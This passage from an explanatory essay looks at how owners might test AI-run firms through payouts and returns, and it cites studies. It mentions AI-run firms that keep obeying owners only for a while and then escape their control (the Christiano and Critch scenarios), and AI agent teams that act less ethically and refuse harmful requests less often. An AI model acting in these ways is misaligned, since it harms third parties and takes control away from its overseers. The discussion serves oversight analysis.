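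A payout that does arrive proves less, because the firm may have borrowed it. If firm B borrows $20 and pays its owners $20, they learn only that lenders trust it. *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2026) studied 11,557 American public companies from 1989 to 2019. Of the companies that made payouts, 43% also raised money in the same year, and a quarter of all the money paid out could not have been paid without that new money. It found that profitable companies with moderate growth often do this to manage their debt and cash, so it isn't a sign of fraud, but owners should subtract new borrowing and share sales from the payout.

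A firm could also pay every small order to keep control of the rest of its money. If it controls $400 and always keeps $20 ready, the owners learn little about the other $380 from a yearly order for $20. They would learn more from larger orders, but those cost a sound firm more. As a compromise, they could order small amounts at irregular intervals and occasionally a large one, without announcing the size or the date. They should also count payouts as a success when they judge the AI. In the vending trials, by contrast, every dollar an agent sent to its owner would have lowered the agent's score.

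Even a large payout shows only that the firm still obeys its owners today, and in Paul Christiano's second scenario that obedience doesn't last.

### A sound firm that fails

If firm A is maturing and goes on investing $100 a year, its average return remains below 10% for years.

| | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total invested in earlier years | $400 | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 |
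| Added profit | $24 | $38 | $52 | $66 | $80 |
| Return | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

Every $100 was worth about $113 when A spent it, yet A fails a test based on current profit until Year 9. Its newest projects earn almost nothing and lower the average return. The share price might reflect the value sooner, as it did with Amazon, but only if investors believed the firm's account of its projects. Investors have little experience of AI-run firms, so they may doubt even an honest account.

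Acting on the result too early would be expensive. If the owners sold A's projects in Year 5 to a buyer who assumed the $24 would never grow, they would receive $240 for projects that would be worth about $539 if they matured as expected. A cheaper response to an early failure would be to reduce the next year's investment and wait to see whether the older projects improve.

### A harmful firm that passes

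The test measures only value to owners. If a firm retains $100, adds $150 to its market value, and causes $80 of damage to its neighbors that it never has to pay for, it passes with $1.50 of market value per dollar retained. But the owners gain $50 while the neighbors lose $80, so people as a whole are $30 worse off.

Owners can also gain legally at someone else's expense. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most in the coffee simulation, an average of $15,925 over 90 days. It refused to inflate its accounts, but it bargained hard and paid farmers about $4 a kilogram for coffee that cost other models $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead was largely a transfer from the farms rather than extra value for the market as a whole. The one-dollar test would still count the whole lead as owner value.

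Firms run by teams of AI agents may be more likely to cause such harm. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams with single agents on consulting and software tasks. The teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, even though the individual agents had been trained to behave ethically. Single agents sometimes refused harmful requests, but the agent that combined the others' work in a team was less likely to refuse. On a task about detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, single agents tended to put more weight on not missing cases than teams did.

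A firm can also pass the test while its owners lose control of it, as happens in Andrew Critch's story. Its share price would fall only once investors noticed that the owners could no longer collect its profits, and by then it might be too late to act.

Changing the deadline can't fix both problems. Giving A until Year 9 would avoid punishing a sound firm, but it would give a dangerous firm nine years to become harder to stop. Owners could allow a long deadline for profits and still check every year whether they have the power to collect.

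People outside the firm need protection that doesn't depend on its owners, who may be pleased with the results. Under Delaware's proposal, consumer-protection and criminal law would still apply, and each AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test company and explain how to complain. But Quinn reports that many records AICs send to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so people harmed by an AIC might find it hard to learn what the regulators knew.
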